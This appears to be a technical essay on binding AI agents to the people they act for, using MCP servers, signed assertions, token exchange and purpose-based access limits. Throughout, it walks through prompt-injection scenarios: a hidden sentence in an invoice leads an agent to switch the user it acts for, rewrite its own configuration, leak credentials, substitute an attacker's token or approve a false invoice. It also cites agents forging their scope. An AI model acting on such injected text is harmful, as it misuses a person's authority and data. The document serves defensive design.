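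A workload identity proves which program is running, but not for whom. If the launcher starts one copy of finance-records for Ana and another for Ben under the same service account, both present the same identity. The database can confirm that the caller is finance-records, but not which employee it is working for. Workload identity is still useful for launch binding, because the service that issues Ana's database credential can use it to verify the launcher. A separate service account for each employee would also identify the person, but administrators would have to maintain a second staff list inside the platform.

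Linux has long used a login user ID to record the person behind a process. When Ana logs in, the system stores her numeric ID with her first process, and every process started from it inherits the ID. If she switches to the administrator's account, her permissions change but her login user ID does not, so the audit log still connects her commands to her. Changing the login user ID after login requires a special privilege. An administrator can also make it unchangeable for everyone, although this causes problems with some kinds of containers.

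Like the login user ID, launch binding sets a value once and applies it to everything that comes after. However, the Linux kernel protects the login user ID, while only the code of finance-records protects `bound.acting_for`. The login user ID also does not decide which files a process may open. The two share another limit. If Ana sends a request to a service that was already running, the service's process keeps the login user ID it started with, which is usually unset.

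### A server that several people can reach

Anyone who can send messages to a launch-bound server acts as the person it was started for. Over stdio, only the process that launched the server normally holds its input and output streams, which is partly why the Model Context Protocol recommends stdio for local servers. But the same message format works over a network. If a developer makes Ana's copy of finance-records available on a network port so that a colleague can try it, the colleague's agent gets Ana's rights. This is the caller identity confusion that Huang and colleagues found in servers with cached credentials.

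A gateway can authenticate each user over HTTP and start a separate stdio process for each one. The July revision removed the session identifier that such gateways used to tell users apart. Alexander suggests selecting the process by the authenticated principal, or by a cookie or header that the gateway issues. The authenticated principal is safer, because a cookie identifies the right person only if the gateway checks whom it belongs to.

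Running a separate process for each person uses memory and adds startup time. If each copy of finance-records needs 80 megabytes, the copies for 400 simultaneous users take up 32 gigabytes before handling any requests. At that scale, a company may prefer one shared server that verifies a token on every request.

### An agent that can change its own settings

Many agents have tools for editing files and running shell commands. A hidden sentence could lead such an agent to change `ACTING_FOR` in the client's configuration file and then crash finance-records. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should restart a stdio server that exits unexpectedly. If the client rereads the file on restart, the new process starts with Ben's name. The agents that forged their scope in Baig and colleagues' experiment exploited the same weakness.

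Without changing the file, the agent could also start a second copy of finance-records from the shell with its own settings. A credential tied to Ana defeats both attempts, because neither gives the agent a credential for Ben. It does not protect the purpose or the subsidiary, because Ana's credential remains valid when those settings change. To protect those settings, the launcher must store them where the agent's operating-system account cannot write, and the agent must not be able to read the credential, since it could then pass the credential to a second copy.

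The agent must not be able to use the launcher. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on local proxies that start stdio servers on request. A malicious script running inside the client steals the token that the client uses to contact the proxy, then uses it to make the proxy run any command. A launcher should therefore accept only the names of approved tasks, never a command line, and require a fresh login from Ana before it starts one.

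These restrictions make the system less convenient. Ana can no longer add a tool server by editing a file, and someone in IT has to approve each new task. Where clients let people add local servers with one click, the Model Context Protocol requires them to show the exact command in full and get approval before running it. The protocol also recommends running the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network.

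### Secrets that other processes can read

A process passes its environment to the processes it starts, except for any values it removes first. On Linux, other programs running under the same account can normally read a process's starting environment, even after that process has deleted its own copy. Local MCP servers run with the client's privileges by default, so an agent's shell tool may well be able to read a password that the client meant only for finance-records.

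With Ana's database credential, the agent could query the database directly, bypassing the purpose and subsidiary checks in finance-records. The database would still refuse to return Ben's payroll record. A hidden sentence could also lead the agent to send the credential to the attacker, who could use it from elsewhere until it expired.

The example settings contain the location of the credential file instead of the credential. This helps only if finance-records runs under a different operating-system account from the agent and only that account can read the file. The launcher then needs permission to start processes under other accounts, which makes the launcher a more valuable target for attackers. finance-records must also clear its environment before starting any helper program.

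The July revision deprecates Sampling, which lets a server use the client's access to a language model. Servers that need a model are to contact its provider directly, so they will soon have their own keys to protect. Descope, which sells a managed vault, recommends keeping such keys in one instead of in environment variables. Whichever vault it uses, a server that fetches a key when it needs one has no copy in its environment for other processes to inherit. The server still needs a credential to open the vault.

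### A purpose that changes during the task

Suppose Ana finishes the invoices and asks the same agent to explain a deduction on her payslip. The agent's purpose is still invoice reconciliation, so finance-records refuses the request. Ana must ask the launcher to stop the process and start another with a new purpose. If the agent could change its purpose through a tool call, text in a supplier's invoice could cause it to do so.

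Restarting the server does not clear the model's context. The invoice with the hidden sentence is still there, and the agent can now read Ana's payslip. If it also has an e-mail tool, the sentence could lead it to send the payslip to the supplier. Changing the agent's purpose therefore calls for a new conversation as well as a new process. Ana loses whatever the agent had learned from the earlier documents and has to repeat anything that still matters.

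MCP's procedure over HTTP is more convenient but gives less protection here. When a token does not cover an operation, the server returns an error naming the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token for these scopes and those it had requested before, to keep permissions it may need for other operations. The agent's permissions therefore tend to grow over a long conversation, and they do not shrink when Ana moves on to a task that needs fewer.

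### Access withdrawn after launch

Ana's agent starts at nine, and at ten she transfers to sales and loses her right to read invoices. finance-records still has her name and a working credential. If the server fixed only her identity at launch and `may_read` checks the company's current rules on every call, the agent's next request to read an invoice fails. If the server also copied her permissions into memory at launch, she keeps her old access until the process ends. Checking the current rules adds a query to every call, and the server has to refuse requests whenever the rules are unavailable.

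Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a server does not look up the rules. If a credential lasts one hour, an agent can keep access for up to an hour after it is withdrawn, or 30 minutes on average if withdrawals happen at random times. A five-minute lifetime cuts the maximum to five minutes but requires 96 credentials over an eight-hour day. An HTTP server must reject an expired token at the next request. A stdio server receives no token with its requests, so it must check its credential's expiry time itself or rely on the database to do it.

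Renewing credentials also complicates the rule that the server reads its settings only once. The launcher cannot change the environment of a running process, so it has to deliver each new credential through a protected file or a private channel. finance-records should fix Ana's name at the start and later accept renewed credentials only if they belong to her.

For urgent cases, such as a dismissal, the launcher can end the process. Under Model Context Protocol's shutdown procedure, the launcher closes the server's input, waits for the server to exit, and kills it if it does not. The launcher needs a record of which processes it started for each person, and the personnel system must notify it when someone's access ends. The launcher must also prevent the client from treating the shutdown as a crash and restarting finance-records with the old settings.

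## Carrying identity in a signed assertion

A finance-records server that all employees share isn't launched with one user's name, so every request has to carry the identity of the person it is made for. The repaired `read_record` took that identity from the access token, which works if the token is a signed assertion.

Some issuers use random strings as access tokens instead. The server then has to ask the issuer what each string stands for, but it needs the same information and makes mostly the same checks.

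### An assertion for Ana

At nine o'clock one morning, the company's login service might issue this assertion to Ana's agent:

```
{"alg": "ES256", "kid": "login-key-3", "typ": "acting-for+jwt"}
.
{"iss": "https://login.company.example",
 "sub": "ana",
 "act": {"sub": "ledger-assistant"},
 "aud": "https://finance-records.company.example",
 "iat": 1791363600,
 "exp": 1791363900,
 "jti": "b7d1c0e4f29a"}
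.
signature
```

The first line identifies the signature algorithm, the signing key and the token type, for which the company chose its own label. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are five minutes apart.

| Claim | What could happen if it were missing or the server ignored it |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Another organisation's login service could vouch for an "ana" of its own, and the server would open this Ana's records |
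| `sub` (subject) | The server would have to take the person's name from a tool argument |
| `act` (actor) | The log would not distinguish Ana from her agent, and the server could not refuse an unapproved agent |
| `aud` (audience) | Any other service that receives an assertion from Ana's agent could use it at finance-records |
| `iat` (issue time) | The server could not enforce its own limit on an assertion's age |
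| `exp` (expiry time) | A copy in an old log file would work indefinitely |
| `jti` (identifier) | The server could not recognise a second presentation of the same assertion |

The signature does not hide anything. The claims are only encoded, and anyone who obtains the assertion can read them.

The `act` claim identifies the program that authenticated to the login service. It does not show which model the program was running or what text was in the model's context.

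### The verifier's checks

When a request arrives, finance-records should go through these steps and refuse the call if any of them fails:

1. Take the assertion from the `Authorization` header and nowhere else.
2. Read `iss` and find it in the server's own list of trusted issuers.
3. Verify the signature with that issuer's key and an algorithm that the server's configuration allows. Then check the token type.
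4. Check that `aud` is exactly the server's own identifier.
5. Check that `exp` is still in the future, that `iat` is not, and that the assertion is not older than the server allows. A tolerance of about a minute covers clocks that disagree.
6. If the server accepts each assertion only once, look up `jti` in its record of used identifiers.
7. Check that the program in `act` is an approved agent and may act for this person.
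8. Find the local account for this combination of `iss` and `sub`, and check that it is active.
9. Authorise the tool call with that account's rights. If a tool argument also names a person, overwrite it with the verified subject.

In step 2, finance-records reads the issuer claim before verifying it. This is safe because the claim only selects a key. If an attacker writes the company's issuer name into an assertion, finance-records will use the company's key and the signature check will fail. If finance-records instead downloaded the key from an address inside the assertion, the attacker could supply both the signature and the key that verifies it.

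Anthropic documents a similar order of checks for services that accept assertions from its AI assistant, Claude. The service checks that the issuer is the one registered for the customer's workspace, fetches that issuer's keys and verifies the signature. It then validates the assertion's type, audience, client, expiry time and identifier.

Step 9 matters most for older tools that still have a `user_id` parameter:

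```
def handle(call, request):
    person = identify(request)               # steps 1 to 8
    if "user_id" in call.arguments:
        call.arguments["user_id"] = person.id
    return run(call, person)
```

If the hidden sentence leads the model to write `ben`, the tool still runs with Ana's identifier. The server should also log the mismatch, because it indicates an attack or a bug. The server must not fall back to the argument when the assertion is missing, because an attacker who can reach the server could then leave out the assertion and choose any name.

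### Exchanging one token for another

Ana's login does not directly produce the assertion above. When she signs in to the agent's application, the login service issues a token with that application as its audience, so finance-records has to refuse it. OAuth Token Exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The agent's application might send this request to the login service, along with its own credentials:

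```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.company.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<Ana's token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
&actor_token=<ledger-assistant's token>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&audience=https://finance-records.company.example
&scope=records.read
```

The subject token identifies the person on whose behalf the application makes the request. The actor token identifies the program that will use the result. The audience specifies the service, and the scope specifies the kinds of access. The login service validates both tokens, applies the company's rules and returns a new token with its type and, usually, its lifetime. It must also report the scope it grants if that differs from the scope requested.

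Whether the result is delegation or impersonation depends on the claims in the new token:

| | Delegation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | Ana's token and ledger-assistant's token | Ana's token only |
| Identity in the new token | `sub` is Ana, `act` is ledger-assistant | `sub` is Ana, with no `act` |
| Log entry at finance-records | "ledger-assistant, for Ana" | "Ana" |

The similarly named `may_act` claim belongs in the token that goes into the exchange. It names a party that is allowed to become the actor for the subject:

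```
{"sub": "ana", "may_act": {"sub": "ledger-assistant"}, ...}
```

If another program, trip-planner, presents a copy of this token with its own actor token, the login service refuses the exchange because trip-planner doesn't match the name in `may_act`. The claim is optional, and a login service can keep the same rule in its own configuration instead. A server must not treat `may_act` as evidence that an agent is acting. Otherwise, when Ana makes a request herself, the server's log would attribute it to ledger-assistant.

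The `act` claim limits the agent's rights only if the server has rules that use it. A server that ignores the claim lets ledger-assistant do everything Ana may do, as it would under impersonation. With suitable rules, finance-records could let Ana change a supplier's bank details but refuse the same change from ledger-assistant acting for Ana. An `act` claim can also contain another `act` claim, to record earlier agents in a chain.

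### From Ana's sign-in to another company's service

So far, the agent and finance-records have used the same login service. Suppose the company replaces finance-records with a service from an accounting-software vendor. The vendor runs its own authorization server, and its API accepts only tokens from that server. Ana could approve the agent's access in her browser, as in ordinary OAuth, but the company's identity provider, the login service its applications share, would have no part in that connection and no record of it.

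Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose a way to route this access through the identity provider. The pattern's informal name is Cross-App Access, and the assertion it relies on is the ID-JAG. For Ana, it works as follows:

1. Ana signs in to the agent's application through the company's identity provider. The application receives an ID token, a signed statement that she has logged in to it.
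2. The application sends the ID token to the identity provider in a Token Exchange request. It names the vendor's authorization server as the audience and the vendor's API as the resource.
3. The identity provider checks that the audience of the ID token is the application now presenting it. It then applies the administrator's rules on whether this application may act for Ana at this vendor. If they allow it, the identity provider signs an ID-JAG and returns it.
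4. The application presents the ID-JAG to the vendor's authorization server and authenticates with the credentials it has registered there.
5. The vendor's authorization server verifies the ID-JAG, finds Ana's account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
6. The application sends the access token with every request to the vendor's API.

Three tokens are involved, and each has a different audience:

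| | ID token | ID-JAG | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company's identity provider | Company's identity provider | Vendor's authorization server |
| Intended recipient | Agent's application | Vendor's authorization server | Vendor's API |
| What it establishes | Ana logged in to this application | The company lets this application request access for Ana | The vendor grants this application access for Ana |

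The identity provider and the vendor can each grant less than the application requested. The vendor therefore keeps control of its API, although it relies on the company to identify Ana. The API never receives the ID-JAG.

The ID-JAG also has a required `client_id` claim, which names the application. The vendor must refuse the ID-JAG unless the application that presents it has authenticated as that client. Someone who copies an ID-JAG from a log would also need the application's credentials to use it. For this reason, Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for programs that can store a secret securely, and browser approval for the rest. They also describe how to tie an ID-JAG to a private key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

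The draft leaves the agent's identity less certain than the person's. The `act` claim is optional in an ID-JAG. The application may include an actor token in its request, but the draft does not define how the identity provider should process it. If one application runs both ledger-assistant and another agent, the vendor may learn the application's name but not which agent made a call. Rules for processing actor tokens would need to prevent an application from combining Ana's valid token with one for an unrelated agent to obtain an ID-JAG that overstates that agent's authority.

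Parecki and colleagues intend the ID-JAG only for access between separate domains. An identity provider must not issue an access token in exchange for an ID-JAG that it issued in the same domain, because this could unintentionally widen access. As long as finance-records stays in-house and uses the company's own login service, ordinary Token Exchange is the appropriate method.

### Approval and withdrawal

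Ana does not approve anything between signing in and the agent's first call to the vendor, because an administrator has already decided that this application may act for employees at this vendor. This saves her an approval screen, but she has one less chance to notice that the agent is about to get access to the company's books.

A change to the central decision also takes time to reach the vendor. In Parecki and colleagues' sample messages, an ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. Suppose the identity provider issues an ID-JAG at 9:00 and the company closes Ana's account at 9:01. The application could still exchange the ID-JAG just before 9:05 and use the access token until almost 9:05 the next morning. The draft does not prescribe these lifetimes. With a ten-minute access token, access would end by 9:15.

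When an access token expires, the application may submit the same ID-JAG again if it is still valid. The draft advises vendors against giving the application a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens. Without one, the application must return to the identity provider once the ID-JAG expires, and the identity provider can then refuse to issue another.

### Status and use in MCP

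The newest version of the specification, draft 04, is dated 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November 2026. Parecki and colleagues are developing the specification in the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is still a work in progress. It grew out of a proposal by Parecki (2025), *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, on which the working group issued a call for adoption in August 2025.

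MCP already uses the ID-JAG in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the project declared stable in June. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers, describes the ID-JAG as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension is meant to replace separate consent prompts for each server with a single login.

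The Model Context Protocol announcement names Okta, a company that sells login services, as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic has added the extension to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor also supports it. The first servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

The extension is labelled stable, but some products that use it have been released only as betas. Okta (2026) described its connection to Claude as a beta programme on 18 June, and Atlassian described its own support as a private beta. Atlassian's server follows the draft's division of control by validating the company's assertion and then issuing its own access token with a limited scope.

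The extension also removes a common source of mistaken identity. In the ordinary browser flow, Ana might accidentally choose her private account with the vendor, and her agent could then copy company invoices into it. Enterprise-Managed Authorization avoids this because she doesn't have to choose an account.

Model Context Protocol also advertises a single audit trail at the identity provider. That trail can show which servers Ana's client obtained access to, but not the tool calls, which go directly from the client to each server. To find out whether the agent asked for `payroll-ben`, an auditor needs the server's own log.

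### Keeping the assertion away from the model

There are two reasons why the model should not hold a signed assertion and write it into a tool argument, even though the signature prevents the model from changing it unnoticed.

One risk is theft, because most of these assertions are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. As with the database credential, a hidden sentence could lead the model to send Ana's token to the supplier, who could then use it himself.

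The other is substitution. Suppose finance-records is now the vendor's service and the supplier is also a customer, so he can get a valid access token for his own account. He puts the token in an invoice with an instruction to use it for the next upload. If the model supplies that token, finance-records receives a genuine assertion, correctly identifies the supplier as the subject, and puts Ana's documents into his account. No signature check can detect this, because the supplier has not forged anything.

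The client should therefore keep the token in its own memory and attach it after the model writes the tool call. Model Context Protocol also forbids clients to put the token in a URL's query string, which often ends up in logs and browser histories.

The token must stay out of tool results and any logs the agent can read, as well as the prompt. Tool results enter the model's context, so finance-records must not include the request headers in an error message. Model Context Protocol warns that an attacker can steal tokens that a client has stored or a server has logged, and that requests made with them look legitimate.

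### Checking the audience

Ana may also connect her agent to trip-planner, an outside company's travel-booking service. Suppose trip-planner accepts tokens from the same issuer as finance-records. Its operator then receives a genuine assertion about Ana every time her agent calls it. If finance-records checked only the issuer and signature, the operator could present that assertion there and read the invoices. The audience check blocks this because the token names trip-planner, not finance-records.

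For the check to work, MCP clients must tell the issuer which service the token is for. They do this by naming the server in a `resource` parameter, both when they ask for authorisation and when they request the token. They must include the parameter even if the authorization server does not support it. An authorization server that ignores it may issue a token with no audience, or one that covers every service in the company. finance-records must refuse a token not intended for it, even if the company then has to fix or replace its authorization server before anyone can connect.

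The token's audience must match the server's address exactly. Model Context Protocol allows a server's address with or without a final slash but recommends leaving it out. A developer whose tokens fail because of that slash might decide to accept any audience that starts with the right address. That check would also accept `https://finance-records.company.example.attacker.example`, which belongs to somebody else.

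Parecki and colleagues add a rule that an ID-JAG may have only one audience. If an assertion named both finance-records and trip-planner, the operator of either service could present the copy it received to the other.

### Passing a token on

finance-records may itself need another service, such as an archive of scanned invoices. The easiest way to reach the archive is to forward the token that Ana's client sent. Model Context Protocol calls this token passthrough and forbids it. A server must not accept tokens that the issuer did not intend for it, and it must not pass such tokens on. The same prohibition already applied in the November 2025 revision.

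Forwarding works only if one of the two services skips its audience check. If the archive accepts tokens for finance-records, Ana's client can call the archive directly with the token it already holds, avoiding finance-records' rate limits, monitoring and any checks on the purpose of access. If the token instead names the archive and finance-records accepts it, finance-records has admitted a caller without proof that the issuer meant the token for it.

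Model Context Protocol lists further consequences. The archive's log may attribute the request to the original client instead of finance-records, which makes incidents harder to investigate. The archive may also assume that finance-records already validated the token. An attacker who compromises one of several services that accept the same token can use any token found there at the others.

The safe alternative is for finance-records to perform another Token Exchange. It sends the login service Ana's token as the subject token and its own token as the actor token, and requests a new token for the archive. The archive can then check that `aud` contains its own name, apply Ana's rights and record that finance-records made the request. This requires an extra network call, which finance-records can avoid on later requests by reusing the new token until it expires.

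finance-records could also log in to the archive with an account of its own. This does not break the rule against passthrough, but the archive no longer receives Ana's identity. finance-records must then check her rights to every scan itself, and an omission would make it a confused deputy like the compiler at Tymshare.

### A compromised issuer

An attacker who steals `login-key-3` can sign an assertion with Ben as the subject, ledger-assistant as the actor, the correct audience and a new identifier. The assertion passes every check at finance-records. Short lifetimes do not stop the attacker, because he can sign another assertion whenever he needs one.

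The company can recover by withdrawing the key, but the withdrawal takes effect at each server only when that server refreshes its copy of the issuer's keys. If finance-records refreshes its copy every hour, it may accept forged assertions for up to an hour after the withdrawal. To find forgeries afterwards, the company can compare the identifiers that finance-records accepted with those that the login service recorded when it issued assertions. An identifier that appears only at finance-records is suspicious. This comparison fails if the attacker can also write to the login service's records.

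A vendor with 500 customers can at least limit the damage to one of them by tying each issuer to the customer it belongs to, so that one company's identity provider cannot name another company's employees. If the vendor instead accepts any trusted issuer for any account, a theft at the least careful customer exposes all 500.

Cross-App Access concentrates trust in the identity provider, but companies already place much of that trust there. Whoever controls a company's identity provider can usually log in as any employee to any service that relies on it for single sign-on.

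### Mapping the subject to an account

After verifying an assertion, the server still has to decide which of its accounts belongs to the subject. If two customers' identity providers both use the identifier `1042`, a vendor that looks up only the number may open the wrong person's account. Parecki and colleagues therefore require the identifier to be unique in combination with the issuer. If one issuer serves several organisations, the combination must also include the organisation.

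Some identity providers give the same person a different identifier at each service. The ID-JAG for Ana must contain the identifier that the vendor would receive if she logged in there herself. If the identity provider instead uses her identifier for the agent's application, the vendor may not find her account. A vendor that creates accounts automatically may then create a second account for her, with different rights.

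E-mail addresses can also lead to the wrong account. The draft recommends including an e-mail address, the vendor's own identifier for the person, or both, which helps when someone has not yet logged in to the vendor's service. Unlike the address in the ServiceNow case, this one comes from a trusted issuer, so an outsider cannot choose it. But if Ana leaves and the company gives her address to a new employee, a vendor that matches on the address will give the new employee her account. A safer vendor would use the address at most once, to link the account, and then rely on the issuer's permanent identifier.

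SAML, an older login standard, has similar problems. Some SAML names are unique only within one service, so the draft forbids matching on the name alone unless the vendor has explicitly defined it as the full identifier for that issuer.

### An agent that holds assertions for several people

At the end of the month, Ana and Ben might share a chat with ledger-assistant. The client then holds a genuine token for each of them, and both tokens name an approved agent. If the client attaches Ben's token to a call that Ana asked for, finance-records cannot detect the mistake.

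The client should therefore select the token according to who logged in and started the task, and the choice must not depend on the model. Suppose the client offers the model an `on_behalf_of` parameter and uses it to select a token. The hidden sentence can then lead the model to write `ben`, and the client will attach a valid assertion for him. This repeats the original `user_id` error in the client, where the server cannot correct it.

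If Ana and Ben share a context, the agent can mix their data even when it uses the correct token on every call. When Ben asks about his payslip, the agent reads it with his token and the contents enter the context. The agent may then include those contents in its answer to Ana's next question. A separate context for each person prevents this, but then Ana and Ben can no longer work with the agent in the same conversation.

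An application that serves many people is an attractive target for attackers. Parecki and colleagues allow an identity provider to accept a refresh token in place of the ID token, so that the application can obtain a new ID-JAG without another login. An attacker who takes over an application that holds refresh tokens for 400 employees may be able to obtain access for all of them, even while nobody is logged in. The company can reduce this risk by deleting a person's refresh token when the task ends, or by requiring a new login each day.

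### A valid signature on an unwanted call

Suppose finance-records also has a tool for marking invoices as reconciled, and the login service has granted the agent access to it. At 9:02, the agent reads invoice-0412 because Ana asked it to. At 9:03, it follows the hidden sentence and marks a false invoice as reconciled. Both requests carry the assertion that the login service signed at 9:00, and both pass every check. The assertion contains no tool name or arguments, so its signature cannot show which call Ana wanted.

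An ID-JAG may also record when Ana logged in and whether she used a hardware key or another second factor. The identity provider can require a more recent login before it issues the ID-JAG. Both give better evidence that Ana was present when she signed in, but no evidence about a call the model wrote later.

The identity provider can narrow the access with `authorization_details`, an optional claim that lists permitted actions, locations and kinds of data:

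```
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "accounting_records",
   "actions": ["read"],
   "locations": ["https://finance-records.company.example/north/invoices"]}]
```

If the server enforces this claim, the agent could read North's invoices but not mark any as reconciled. This restriction does not help if Ana's task includes marking invoices.

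## Declaring a purpose and enforcing it

An agent correctly bound to Ana can still misuse any of her permissions. Suppose accounts clerks may export supplier bank details because they need them to pay bills. If the agent follows the hidden sentence and tries to export the details of all 900 suppliers, its request passes every identity check and is within Ana's permissions.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) traces this problem to credentials that allow more than the user's request requires. A company may have good reasons to let an agent both read and export records, but the credential then permits exports even when a user asks only for a summary.

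A declared purpose further limits what an agent can do with a person's authority. The server should run only the calls that both Ana's rights and her declared purpose allow. A purpose cannot add to Ana's rights, so even a badly chosen one cannot give the agent access to Ben's payroll record. It can still leave the agent with too much of Ana's own access, or block work she needs done.

The launch-bound version of finance-records made this check with a function called `permits`. The check's usefulness depends on what `permits` compares and who supplied the purpose.

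### Purposes attached to data

In 2002, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM argued in *Hippocratic Databases* that database systems should take responsibility for the privacy of the data they manage. They named their proposal after the physicians' oath and offered a preliminary design. As eWeek's *Data Security Oath* describes it, each piece of data carries a policy that specifies why the owner collected it, who may receive it and how long the owner may keep it.

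Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, summarise how such a database uses these policies. It tags data with allowed purposes at collection and filters later queries against the tags. Byun and Li then developed purpose-based access control for relational databases, with the purposes arranged in a hierarchy. Ana's company might use this one:

```
company-business
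    accounting
        invoice-reconciliation
        supplier-payment
    payroll
        salary-payment
        payslip-query
    marketing
```

Each record has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Permission for a purpose includes everything below it in the tree, so data allowed for accounting is also available for invoice reconciliation. Prohibitions take priority and work in both directions. If a record prohibits invoice reconciliation, a request for the broader purpose of accounting must fail too, because it would include the prohibited use. The `permits` function could therefore look like this:

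```
def permits(purpose, record):
    if purpose not in at_or_below(record.allowed):   return False
    if purpose in at_or_below(record.prohibited):    return False
    if purpose in above(record.prohibited):          return False
    return True
```

| Data | Allowed | Prohibited | Request for invoice reconciliation | Request for a payslip query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice-0412 | Accounting | None | Passes | Fails |
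| Supplier bank details | Accounting | Invoice reconciliation | Fails | Fails |
| Ana's payroll record | Payroll | None | Fails | Passes |
| Ben's payroll record | Payroll | None | Fails | Passes, but Ana's rights do not cover it |

In the second row, the server blocks the export of supplier bank details while Ana's agent is reconciling invoices, though she can still get them for a supplier payment. The last row shows why the server needs both checks, since a payslip query is a proper use of Ben's record when Ben makes it. A record without labels has an empty set of allowed purposes, so the function refuses access until somebody labels the record.

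The function relies on the purpose it receives, so the purpose, like Ana's name, has to come from a launch setting, a signed claim or another source the model cannot change. The company must also decide who may declare which purpose. Zhu and Wang mention two established methods, conditional roles and query modification, in the second of which the database adds the purpose restriction to each query. Roles could let a clerk in accounts, but not one in marketing, declare supplier payment as a purpose.

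Someone also has to choose labels for every kind of record and revise them when the company starts using data in a new way. If the labels are too strict, employees will ask for a general purpose that always works, and the check will soon restrict very little.

### Codes, structured permissions and free text

A purpose can be a code from a fixed list, a structured permission with specific limits, or a sentence in ordinary language. The format affects how precisely a server can enforce the purpose.

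| Form | Example | Who declares it | Who checks it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | `invoice-reconciliation` | Ana picks it from a form, or an organisation puts it in a signed request | The server compares it with the labels on the data | The code is false, or covers more than the task needs |
| Structured permission | Read North's invoices for September | An application or agent proposes it, and Ana or an administrator approves it | The tool server compares every call with the limits | A limit is missing or does not match what the person meant |
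| Free text | "Reconcile last month's invoices" | Ana types it | A person or a model has to interpret it first | The interpretation is wrong |

HL7, the organisation behind the main standards for exchanging health records, maintains a list of purpose-of-use codes, such as `TREAT` for treatment, `HPAYMT` for payment and `HRESCH` for research. Its security guide for UDAP, a scheme for authenticating applications across organisations, defines a claim for these codes in the signed token that an application presents when it requests access.

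The signature shows which organisation declared the purpose, but not whether the declaration is true. If a clinic employee looks up a neighbour out of curiosity and the clinic's software sends `TREAT`, the receiving hospital gets the same request as it would from a treating doctor. The hospital can make such misuse harder by checking the code against other evidence, such as a referral or an appointment.

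Khanzadeh and colleagues give a more detailed medical example, in which the decision depends on both the purpose and the requester's relationship to the patient. A cardiologist wants to know whether a patient's medicines interact. The rules for a treating specialist with that purpose are:

| Kind of record | Decision |
|---|---|
| Prescriptions and allergies | Permit |
| Heart diagnoses | Permit |
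| Psychiatric diagnoses | Refuse |
| Notes from therapy sessions | Refuse |
| Billing | Refuse |

Of the ten facts in the patient's sample record, seven pass. The design then removes anything the question does not strictly require, which eliminates a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a mistake. The patient takes one of the drugs for this disorder, and a cardiologist may need to know that to judge the risk. The researchers have not built or tested the system, but the example shows that an overly narrow purpose can harm the person it is meant to protect.

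A code also says nothing about quantity or time. With `invoice-reconciliation`, Ana's agent could read invoices from ten years ago, although she asked about September. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allows for more specific limits. It defines the `authorization_details` format that an ID-JAG can carry. The company could create its own type for Ana's task:

```
"authorization_details": [
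  {"type": "invoice_reconciliation",
   "actions": ["read", "mark_reconciled"],
   "subsidiary": "north",
   "period": "2026-09",
   "max_amount": 5000}]
```

The application requests these limits, and the authorization server includes the approved limits in the token. finance-records must apply every field to every call. If it does not recognise `max_amount`, it must refuse the request, because ignoring the field would give the agent more authority than anyone approved.

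The agent can no longer read old invoices or mark a 50,000-euro invoice as reconciled. A false September invoice to North for 4,000 euros would still pass because it satisfies every limit.

### Limits that the agent proposes

Few clerks would write such a permission by hand. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes that the agent write it and the person approve it. In its example, a shopper tells an agent to add something cheap to her cart on the night of 11 November.

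1. The agent turns the request into a policy in Rego, a language for access rules. The sample policy allows transactions of up to $50.
2. The agent signs a proposal that contains the policy, an identity token for the shopper and another for the agent's own program. It sends the proposal to the shop's authorization server.
3. The authorization server validates the proposal and describes the operation to the shopper on a page that it controls.
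4. If she approves, the server registers the policy. It issues an access token that contains the policy's identifier and a signed record of what the page displayed, what she clicked and when.
5. The shop's API verifies the token and applies the policy before carrying out the agent's request.

Liu and colleagues treat the program around the model as trusted, but not the model itself. The model may suggest that "cheap" means $50, but the policy takes effect only after the shopper sees the figure and agrees to it. In a dispute, the signed record helps establish whether her request was vague, the agent misread it, or the page was misleading.

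The sample messages also show how this can go wrong. The shopper approves a page stating that the agent will add items under $50 to her cart during a promotion that ends at 23:59. The policy only checks that the transaction is no more than $50. It does not mention the cart, so it would also allow a purchase, and it sets no total, so it would allow twenty purchases. The token's expiry time enforces only the deadline. Because the API enforces the policy and not the text she approved, a careless or manipulated translation of that text can let the agent do more than she agreed to.

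The agent does not send the shopper's original words to the authorization server, and including a reference to them is optional, so the server may have little to compare the proposal with. If a hidden instruction on a product page changed the proposed limit from $50 to $500, the shopper would have to notice the higher limit on the approval page.

The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Version 02 dates from March 2026 and expired on 17 September. The proposal's spending limit covers a class of actions, which is a weaker commitment than approving one exact purchase.

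### Deriving limits from a request

Zhu and Wang start from free text and turn it into limits on the server. In their system, a gateway reads the user's request and issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request appears to justify. For Ana's task, the certificate might contain:

- the permitted kinds of action, such as reading and summarising, and the prohibited ones, such as exporting and deleting
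- the records covered, such as North's invoices for September
- limits on the effects, such as an amount or a number of items
- a confidence score and an expiry time
- the user, application and session to which the certificate belongs

The gateway may derive the certificate only from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages and tool results can help the agent plan, but they cannot add permissions. This protection would fail if Ana pasted the invoice into her own message, because the supplier's text would then be part of the trusted request.

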